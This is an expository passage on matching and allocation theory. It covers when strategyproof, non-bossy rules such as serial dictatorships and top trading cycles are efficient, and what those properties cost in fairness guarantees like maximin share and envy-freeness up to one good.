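Demeulemeester and Klaus show in *Pairwise efficiency and monotonicity imply Pareto efficiency in (probabilistic) object allocation* that, when agents may report any ranking, a monotonic and non-wasteful rule is efficient if it never leaves two agents who would both gain by swapping objects. The theorem assumes neither neutrality nor ownership. So a strategyproof, non-bossy and non-wasteful rule with pairwise tie-breaking is efficient.

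*Breaking Ties among Equals* proves that the rules with these four properties are exactly the sequential dictatorships. If, for each pair of agents, the rule must favour the same one whenever their reports are identical, only serial dictatorships remain, and non-bossiness need not be assumed.

These conditions apply only where two agents submit the same ranking. With four agents and four goods, all the reports differ at about 77% of profiles. But strategyproofness links the outcomes at those profiles to the outcomes at the others, so a rule that breaks ties consistently has little freedom even where all the reports differ. Like neutrality, pairwise tie-breaking is incompatible with respecting prior ownership, because under prior ownership the winner between two owners depends on whose good they both prefer.

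### Renaming within categories

Mackin and Xia describe a seminar in which each student gets one topic and one date, and there are as many of each as there are students. Students may rank the pairs of topic and date in any strict order. Mackin and Xia require only that renaming the topics or the dates renames the outcome accordingly. They prove that a rule with this property is strategyproof and non-bossy if and only if it is a serial dictatorship, in which each student in turn takes her favourite remaining pair.

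Efficiency follows by the same method as for single goods. Suppose the rule selects A, and B is a Pareto improvement. Each student has one topic and one date in both allocations, so we can rename the topics and the dates to turn every student's pair in A into her pair in B. The two renamings need not have the same cycles. Now let each student rank her pair in B first and her pair in A second, if the two differ. The rule still selects A by monotonicity, and after the renaming it selects B. If the students then return to the reports they made before the renaming, each ranks her pair in B first, so the rule must still select B. This contradicts its selection of A for the same reports.

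At the end of their proof, Mackin and Xia assume that the renaming also turns each student's pair in B back into her pair in A. That is true if students swap in twos, but not if three of them trade in a cycle. Returning to the constructed reports repairs the proof.

The result depends on students being able to rank pairs in any order. Suppose two students have lexicographic preferences over topics t₁ and t₂ and dates d₁ and d₂, with the rankings

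- student 1: d₁ ≻ t₁ ≻ d₂ ≻ t₂
- student 2: t₁ ≻ d₁ ≻ t₂ ≻ d₂.

Student 1 chooses a topic, student 2 chooses a date, and each also gets what the other leaves. The rule is strategyproof because each student's choice determines which item she gets from that category and doesn't affect what she gets from the other. It is non-bossy because there are only two students, and it is neutral within each category. Student 1 gets {t₁, d₂} and student 2 gets {t₂, d₁}, although each would rather have the other's pair.

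The proof fails because it needs student 1 to rank {t₂, d₁} first and {t₁, d₂} second. This is impossible under lexicographic preferences, where if {t₂, d₁} is her best pair, {t₁, d₂} is her worst. Babaioff and Manaker Morag's theorem for lexicographic preferences does not cover this case, because its version of neutrality also allows topics to be renamed as dates and dates as topics. No rule that gives every student one topic and one date can satisfy that version.

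### When agents can take nothing

If agents can decline every house, Pycia and Ünver require neutrality only among the houses. Two other conditions then make a group strategyproof rule efficient: it is non-wasteful, and it gives nobody a house she ranks below receiving nothing.

Neutrality only limits how the choosing order can vary. With three agents and at least two houses, it leaves twelve binary serial dictatorships, all of them efficient. In these rules, the order may depend on who has taken a house but not on which house they took, and only six have a fixed order.

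### Goods that already have owners

When agents own the goods at the start, the usual substitute for neutrality is individual rationality, which means no agent gets a good she likes less than her own. It does not require anyone to trade. The rule under which everyone always keeps her own good is individually rational, strategyproof and non-bossy, but not Pareto efficient.

Top trading cycles, which Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf credited to David Gale, lets owners make the exchanges that this rule misses. Each agent points to the owner of her favourite good. At least one cycle must form, though it may be a single agent pointing to herself. Each agent in a cycle takes the good of the agent she points to and leaves, and the others repeat the procedure with what remains. Suppose agents 1 to 4 own a, b, c and d. Agent 1 likes b best, agent 2 likes a best, agent 3 ranks b ≻ d ≻ c ≻ a, and agent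 4 ranks b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a. Agents 1 and 2 swap first. Since b is then gone, agents 3 and 4 point to each other and swap too.

Top trading cycles is efficient because each agent gets her favourite of the goods still available. In 1994 Jinpeng Ma proved that when agents may report any strict ranking, it is the only rule that is individually rational, strategyproof and Pareto efficient. These three properties therefore imply non-bossiness, because top trading cycles is group strategyproof.

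Ma's theorem assumes efficiency rather than deriving it. *Pair-efficient reallocation of indivisible objects* (Ekici, 2024) weakens this assumption to pair-efficiency, which means no two agents would both gain by swapping the goods they receive. Top trading cycles is still the only strategyproof and individually rational rule that satisfies this condition, so full efficiency follows.

The difficulty is showing that three or more agents must trade in a cycle when no two of them want to swap. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own a, b and c and report the rankings bac, cba and acb. By individual rationality, each agent gets her favourite or keeps her own good, so either all three trade or nobody does. Pair-efficiency allows both outcomes. *TTC Domains* (Goel and Tamura, 2026) determines which one occurs by changing agent 1's report while the other two keep theirs.

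| Agent 1 reports | She gets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| cab | c | If she kept a, agent 3 would keep c, and the two would want to swap |
| bca | b | She could get c by reporting cab, so she gets b or c; if she got c, agent 2 would keep b, and the two would want to swap |
| bac | b | She could get b by reporting bca |

At the original profile, agent 1 therefore gets b, so agent 2 must get c and agent 3 must get a. This argument applies to any first-round cycle once each agent in it reports a ranking with the good she points to at the top and her own good second. Strategyproofness and individual rationality then preserve the trade as the agents return to their true rankings. The same reasoning covers cycles in later rounds.

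### When the necessary reports are missing

The table uses cab and bca to move from a two-agent swap to a three-agent cycle. If agents cannot report such rankings, a rule can be pair-efficient without being Pareto efficient. Goel and Tamura give an example in which agents 1, 2 and 3 own a, b and c, and each has only two possible rankings. Agent 1 may report abc or bac, agent 2 may report bca or cba, and agent 3 may report cab or acb. The only good agent 1 might prefer to her own is b, and for agents 2 and 3 it is c and a respectively. No two agents can both gain by swapping, so the rule under which nobody trades is pair-efficient. It is also strategyproof, non-bossy and individually rational, but at bac, cba and acb all three would gain by trading.

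The same failure can occur when all agents share one domain. Suppose each may report only bac, cba or acb. The rule follows top trading cycles, except that everyone keeps her own good when agents 1, 2 and 3 report bac, cba and acb. Agent 1 cannot gain by lying at this profile. If she reports acb, nothing changes, and if she reports cba, she swaps with agent 3 and gets c, her last choice. By symmetry, the other two agents cannot gain either. The rule is strategyproof, non-bossy, individually rational and pair-efficient, but it is not Pareto efficient. In the proof, agent 1 could report cba in place of cab and still get c, but no report in the domain can replace bca. Demeulemeester and Klaus's theorem does not extend to this domain either, because the rule is monotonic and, with no spare goods, cannot be wasteful.

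On other small domains, pair-efficiency is enough by itself. Mandal (2025), in *Efficient reallocation of indivisible resources*, proves that it is equivalent to Pareto efficiency when all preferences are single-peaked. To see why, suppose several agents in our building would gain by trading flats in a cycle. The agent on the lowest floor must move up and the agent on the highest must move down. Going up through the flats in the cycle, we therefore find one whose holder would move up, followed immediately by one whose holder would move down. That next flat is either the upward mover's destination or on the way to it, so with single-peaked preferences she prefers it to her own. The downward mover likewise prefers her flat to his own, so the two would gain by swapping.

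Single-peaked preferences therefore do not endanger efficiency, but they allow rules other than top trading cycles. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own flats a, b and c and report cba, cba and abc. Under top trading cycles, agents 1 and 3 swap and agent 2 keeps b. But a rule can instead give b to agent 1, c to agent 2 and a to agent 3, which is also efficient. This alternative would be impossible if agent 1 could also report cab and agent 3 could also report acb, each ranking her own flat second. If they made these reports, individual rationality and pair-efficiency would force the rule to let them swap. Strategyproofness and individual rationality would then preserve the swap as first agent 3 and then agent 1 returned to her original report. But neither cab nor acb is single-peaked, so the agents cannot submit them.

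Goel and Tamura identify exactly when Ma's and Ekici's theorems hold on a common domain of strict rankings. Their top-two condition requires that, within every subset of the goods, any two goods that can each rank first can also rank first and second, in either order. Top trading cycles is the only individually rational, strategyproof and pair-efficient rule on any domain that satisfies this condition. For any other domain, they construct a rule that differs from top trading cycles but is also individually rational, strategyproof and Pareto efficient.

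The condition holds for single-dipped preferences, where each agent has a least favourite position and likes goods better the farther they are from it in either direction. It also holds when agents must agree that some goods are better than others but may rank the rest freely, as patients might all prefer younger donor kidneys to older ones. But excluding even a small share of rankings can make it fail. With ten goods, it fails if the only excluded rankings are those that put one particular good first and another particular good second, which make up one ranking in 90.

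*On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* limits reports in another way, by letting agents rank only the types of house. Top trading cycles can still work if each agent has a fixed order for choosing among identical houses. Klaus shows by a counterexample with five agents that the resulting rules are not the only ones with Ma's three properties.

Agents 1 to 3 each own a house of type a, and agents 4 and 5 each own one of type b. Klaus's rule follows top trading cycles with certain fixed orders, except when every agent prefers the type she does not own. At that profile, top trading cycles would have agent 1 swap with agent 4 and agent 2 swap with agent 5, while agent 3 kept her house. Under Klaus's rule, agent 1 keeps her house, and the other four trade in a cycle and each get the type they prefer. This outcome is also efficient, because only two of the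 three agents who want a house of type b can get one.

The rule is also group strategyproof. An agent who falsely claims to prefer her own type gets a house of that type. So at this profile only agent 1 could tell such a lie without ending up worse off, and her lie would not change the outcome.

No choice of fixed orders can reproduce this rule. When agent 5 prefers her own type and the others all want to trade, agent 4 trades with agent 1, so agent 4 must rank agent 1's house first among those of type a. When agent 4 is the one who prefers her own type, agent 5 trades with agent 1, so agent 5 must also rank agent 1's house first. With these orders, when everyone wants to trade, agent 1 would trade with one of them under top trading cycles, but she does not trade under Klaus's rule.

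In the usual proof, agent 1 would put the house she is to receive at the top of her ranking and her own house second. She cannot do this here because each of those houses has an identical copy, and she can report only which type she prefers. In Klaus's example, this restriction allows an additional rule but no inefficient one. Klaus shows that with two types, pair-efficiency still implies Pareto efficiency. In any Pareto improvement, some agent moves to the type she prefers. Since the number of houses of each type is fixed, another agent must move the opposite way, and because she is no worse off, she must prefer the type she moves to. Those two agents would both gain by swapping houses, so the original allocation was not pair-efficient.

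## What the three properties cost in fairness

Suppose five people with equal claims share 20 goods and have additive preferences. By Theorem 1, a rule with the three properties must be a serial-quota rule, so somebody has to fix the order and the quotas before seeing any reports. Even if each quota is four, the first four people take 16 goods before the last person chooses, so if she cares about only five of the goods, she may get none of them. If the rule gives out every good and leaves nobody empty-handed, only the quotas 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 guarantee her one of the five. But those quotas give people very unequal shares when all the goods are worth about the same. Babaioff and Manaker Morag use a similar example with 1,000 goods to argue that any fixed quotas are very unfair for some preferences.

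### The best guarantee a serial-quota rule can give

An agent's maximin share is the value she can secure by dividing the goods into n bundles and receiving the worst. If five agents share 20 goods of nearly equal value, each agent's share is worth about four goods. If an agent cares about only five goods and likes them equally, her share is worth one of them.

For additive preferences and at least n + 2 goods, Babaioff and Manaker Morag prove that no rule with the three properties can guarantee every agent more than

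1 / ⌊(m − n + 2)/2⌋

of her maximin share, where ⌊x⌋ is the integer part of x. With five agents and 20 goods, (m − n + 2)/2 is 8.5, so the best possible guarantee is one eighth. The proof combines Theorem 1 with a bound for serial-quota rules that Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis published in 2016.

The quotas 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 achieve this guarantee. The person who chooses fourth has the weakest protection. The goods can be divided into five bundles that she values at no less than her maximin share each. Three goods are gone by her turn, so at least two of these bundles are still complete. Together they contain at most 17 goods, so one has at most eight. The best remaining good is therefore worth at least an eighth of her share, and she takes it. The same reasoning guarantees the first two people a quarter of their shares and the third a sixth. The last person gets her full share, because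 she takes everything left, including at least one complete bundle.

The fourth person can get as little as one eighth of her share. Suppose she values three goods at 8 each and the other 17 at 1 each. Her share is 8, because she can put each of the three valuable goods in its own bundle and divide the rest into bundles of eight and nine. If the first three people take the valuable goods, she gets a good worth 1. Slightly different values would remove the ties and barely change the ratio.

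No other quotas do better. Someone with a quota of zero gets nothing. If everyone has a positive quota and one of the first four people has at least two, those four can take the only five goods the last person cares about. To avoid both outcomes, each of the first four must have a quota of one, but then the fourth person can still end up with an eighth of her share, whatever the last person gets.

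Pareto efficiency makes the guarantee worse because it allows each agent after the first at most one good. If five agents share 20 goods and each must get something, the quotas must be 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The first four agents then take 19 goods, which may include every good the last agent cares about. Whenever there are more goods than agents, an efficient rule with the three properties guarantees no positive fraction of the maximin share.

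### Envy after removing one good

An allocation is envy-free up to one good if any agent who envies another's bundle would stop envying it once some single good was removed from it. Babaioff and Manaker Morag show that under additive preferences, a rule with the three properties can guarantee this for n agents only if it gives out at most n + 1 goods. For our five people, such a rule can give out at most six of the 20 goods and must throw away at least 14.

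Each agent who chooses before the last can have a quota of at most one good. If one of them took two or more, the last agent might value those goods far above all the others, and removing one would not end her envy. The last agent can have two goods, because the others could have taken either of them and chose something they liked better, but she cannot have three. If the goods are nearly equal in value, an agent with one good would still envy her for the two left after one is removed.

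The table compares four sets of quotas for five agents and 20 goods, listed in choosing order.

| Quotas | Goods given out | Guaranteed fraction of maximin share | Envy-free up to one good? | Efficient for additive preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 0 | No | No |
| 16, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 16 | 20 | 1/8 | No | No |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 6 | 1/8 | Yes | No |

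The conflict over envy disappears when preferences are lexicographic. Under the quotas 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16, each of the first four agents prefers her one good to all 16 of the last agent's goods together, because she ranks it above each of them. Nobody envies a one-good bundle once that good is removed, so the outcome is envy-free up to one good. It is also Pareto efficient under these preferences.

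### Fairer rules that agents can manipulate

Much better guarantees are possible without strategyproofness. Babaioff and Manaker Morag cite a neutral and non-bossy 2019 algorithm by Garg, McGlaughlin and Taki that guarantees every agent half her maximin share. In 2024, Akrami and Garg raised the guaranteed fraction to slightly above three quarters, though no rule can guarantee everyone her full share. For five agents and 20 goods, adding strategyproofness to neutrality and non-bossiness therefore lowers the best guarantee from at least a half to an eighth, and the gap widens as the number of goods grows.

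Round-robin picking gives out every good and is envy-free up to one good. Of any two agents, the one who picks earlier in each round prefers her pick to the later agent's pick in that round, so she feels no envy. The later agent prefers each of her picks to the earlier agent's pick in the next round, so removing the earlier agent's first pick ends any envy.

But agents can gain by lying. In the earlier example with four goods, agent 1 gained by taking b first, because agent 2 ranked a last. Suppose the two agents value the goods as follows.

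| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The lie gives agent 1 {a, b} instead of {a, c} and raises her value from 15 to 19, while agent 2's value falls from 13 to 9. Agent 2 values agent 1's new bundle at 12, so she envies it, but she would not if b were removed. Removing one item is always enough to end an honest agent's envy of another agent, whatever the others do, because the argument depends only on the honest agent's own picks.

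This kind of manipulation happens in practice. Chernulich and Yenmez cite a 2012 study by Budish and Cantillon of a course draft at Harvard Business School, where students substantially misreported their preferences and were materially worse off as a result.

When the goods do not divide evenly, Chernulich and Yenmez propose letting the agents who receive fewer goods pick first in every round. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol share seven tickets, which they all rank from 1 (best) to 7. Carol gets three tickets and the others get two each. They pick in the order Alice, Bob, Carol, then Bob, Alice, Carol, then Carol again. Alice gets tickets 1 and 5, Bob gets 2 and 4, and Carol gets 3, 6 and 7. Neither Alice nor Bob would envy Carol if she lost one of her tickets, whichever it was. Bob picks before Alice in the second round, which makes up for picking after her in the first.

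A serial-quota rule can compensate agents who get fewer goods and still be strategyproof, by letting everyone with the smaller quota choose before anyone with the larger one. But limiting envy between all pairs of agents conflicts with strategyproofness, because it requires agents to pick in rounds.

### How far the conflict extends

Chernulich and Yenmez ask whether a weaker incentive condition would help. A rule is weakly strategyproof if an agent can never lie to get a different bundle that dominates, good by good, the one she gets by telling the truth. The condition doesn't rule out lies that get her a bundle she can't compare with the truthful one in this way. They also define envy-freeness up to one good by domination, so it must hold for all positive additive values consistent with the agents' rankings.

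Each row of the table states an impossibility. Under the conditions listed, no rule of the given kind is envy-free up to one good.

| Agents | Kind of rule | Incentive condition | Number of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Draft rules | Weak strategyproofness | At least two agents get more than one good |
| Two | Neutral rules that give out every good | Weak strategyproofness | At least four |
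| Any number | Neutral, non-bossy rules that give out every good | The truthful bundle dominates every bundle a lie could get | At least two agents get more than one good |

The two-agent result doesn't assume non-bossiness, but this doesn't make it more general, because two agents who share out every good cannot be bossy. The result does show that the conflict remains under a weaker incentive condition.

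The proof is short for four goods. When both agents report a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, limiting envy requires each to get two goods and neither to get both a and b. Let agent 1 be the one who gets a, so she gets either {a, c} or {a, d}. If she gets {a, c}, then by neutrality she gets her first- and third-ranked goods whenever the two reports agree.

| Agent 1 reports | Agent 2 reports | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
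|---|---|---|---|
| abcd | abcd | {a, c} | {b, d} |
| bdac | bdac | {a, b} | {c, d} |
| abcd | bdac | {a, b} | {c, d} |

In the last row, agent 1 could get her two favourites, {a, b}, by copying agent 2's report, so weak strategyproofness requires that she already get them. Agent 2 then gets {c, d}, but could get her two favourites, {b, d}, by reporting abcd, so the rule is not weakly strategyproof. If agent 1 gets {a, d} in the first row, the same argument works with bcda in place of bdac.

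### Drawing the choosing order at random

Drawing the choosing order by lottery can make a serial-quota rule fairer before anyone chooses. Hosseini and Larson study random serial dictatorship with quotas, which fixes the quota for each position and makes every order of the agents equally likely, so agents with the same preferences have the same chance of getting each good. The rule remains strategyproof because the agents' reports do not affect the lottery.

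Hosseini and Larson prove that under lexicographic preferences, nobody envies another agent's chances, whatever the quotas. Agents compare chances lexicographically too. Each looks first at the probability of getting her favourite good, considers her second choice only if those probabilities are equal, and so on. In one of their examples, the quotas are 2, 1 and 1, and the agents' rankings are

- agent 1: c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d
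- agent 2: a ≻ c ≻ d ≻ b
- agent 3: c ≻ b ≻ d ≻ a.

The six possible orders give these probabilities.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| Agent 2 | 3/6 | 0 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 5/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Agents 1 and 2 are equally likely to get c and equally likely to get a. Agent 1 does not envy agent 2 because she is more likely than agent 2 to get b, her third choice. Agent 2 does not envy agent 1 because she is more likely than agent 1 to get d.

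The general proof pairs each order with the one in which two agents, i and j, swap places. When i chooses before j, she takes the best goods available to her. In the paired order, j chooses from the same goods with the same quota. If j takes a different bundle, i's bundle contains the first good in her ranking on which the two bundles differ. If j takes the same bundle, the agents between them choose as before, and the same comparison applies to the later turn. These lexicographic advantages add up across the pairs, so i never prefers j's chances.

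Under additive preferences, one agent can envy another even when each agent gets one good. Suppose the rankings of agents 1, 2 and 3 are abc, acb and bac. Agent 1 gets a, b and c with probabilities 3/6, 1/6 and 2/6, while agent 3 gets b with probability 5/6 and c with probability 1/6. If agent 1 values a, b and c at 10, 9 and 1, she values her own chances at about 6.8 and agent 3's at about 7.7. With lexicographic preferences, she would not envy agent 3, because agent 3 never gets a.

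No other lottery solves this problem completely. *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* (Ben Zaquen and Holzman, 2026) cites a theorem by Nesterov for agents who each receive at most one good. The theorem shows that a random rule cannot in general meet three conditions at once: it is strategyproof, it always produces an efficient allocation, and no agent envies another under any values consistent with the rankings.

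The lottery also does not help whoever ends up last. Once the order is drawn, the rule is an ordinary serial-quota rule, so the bounds on maximin shares and envy still apply to the final allocation.

A lottery over the order doesn't make picking in rounds strategyproof either. Chernulich and Yenmez give an example with two agents and five goods, in which the order is equally likely to be 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 or 2, 1, 2, 1, 1. Agent 1's true ranking is abcde and agent 2's is acdbe. If agent 1 tells the truth, she gets {a, b} under the first order and {b, d, e} under the second. If she reports acbde before the draw, she still gets {a, b} under the first order but {b, c, e} under the second, which is better because she prefers c to d.

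### Giving up one of the properties

A designer can keep round-robin picking by accepting a weaker reason for agents to be honest. Chernulich and Yenmez prove that under any draft rule, telling the truth maximizes both an agent's worst-case and best-case value over all possible reports by the others. In the round-robin example above, agent 1 gets at least 15 if she tells the truth. If she takes b first and agent 2 then takes a, she gets only 10. A cautious agent who doesn't know what the others want therefore has no reason to lie, but one who can guess may still gain by lying, and the Harvard evidence suggests that many people try to.

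Another approach is to rely on equilibrium. According to work by Amanatidis and co-authors, cited by Chernulich and Yenmez, Nash equilibria of round-robin picking in which agents don't randomize give allocations that are envy-free up to one good under the agents' true values. But this approach is open to Pápai's objection that agents must know one another's preferences.

Giving up neutrality helps fairness very little when there are two agents. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that a strategyproof rule that gives out every good to two agents with additive preferences can be envy-free up to one good only if there are at most four goods. With four goods, a rule that achieves this lets agent 1 choose one good from {a, b} and agent 2 choose one from {c, d}, then gives each agent the good the other left. Both agents can still end up wanting to swap bundles, so the rule restores some fairness but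 not efficiency.

For two agents, the best maximin-share guarantee is 1/⌊m/2⌋ with or without neutrality. With 20 goods, that is a tenth. These results assume that the rule gives out every good, so they leave open whether a non-neutral rule could do better by discarding some. Babaioff and Manaker Morag also leave open whether similar limits hold for three or more agents without neutrality.

A planner could instead divide the goods into types and require neutrality only within each type. For example, the 20 goods might be divided into four types of five, with each agent getting one good of each type. If agents choose in a fixed order within each type and the order reverses from one type to the next, the rule is strategyproof for agents who care about each type separately. Chernulich and Yenmez caution that the rule is fair only within each type. If some types matter much more than others,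 an agent may envy another agent's whole bundle even after one good is removed from it.

Giving up non-bossiness allows somewhat more fairness when there are at least three agents. Chernulich and Yenmez describe a neutral, strategyproof rule that gives out every good and is envy-free up to one good. The rule works as follows with three agents and five goods.

1. Agent 1 gets her favourite good.
2. Agents 2 and 3, in that order, choose one each from the goods agent 1 ranks second and third.
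3. Agents 3 and 2, in that order, choose one each from the goods agent 1 ranks fourth and fifth.

If one good is removed from another agent's bundle, agent 1 does not envy that agent, because only one good is left and she likes her own better. Agents 2 and 3 each choose first once, which limits the envy between them. The rule is bossy because agent 1's ranking of the other goods determines what agents 2 and 3 can choose from. A rule with all three properties could have given out only four goods without breaking the envy limit.

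The construction works only if some agent gets a single good. Nobody has proved whether a similar rule exists for three or more agents who each get at least two, as our five people would if they shared all 20 goods. Chernulich and Yenmez do cite a 2026 theorem by Caspari for agents who all get the same number of goods, at least two each. In that case, no weakly strategyproof rule that gives out every good and is envy-free up to one good is efficient, even in Chernulich and Yenmez's weaker sense, which compares bundles only good by good.
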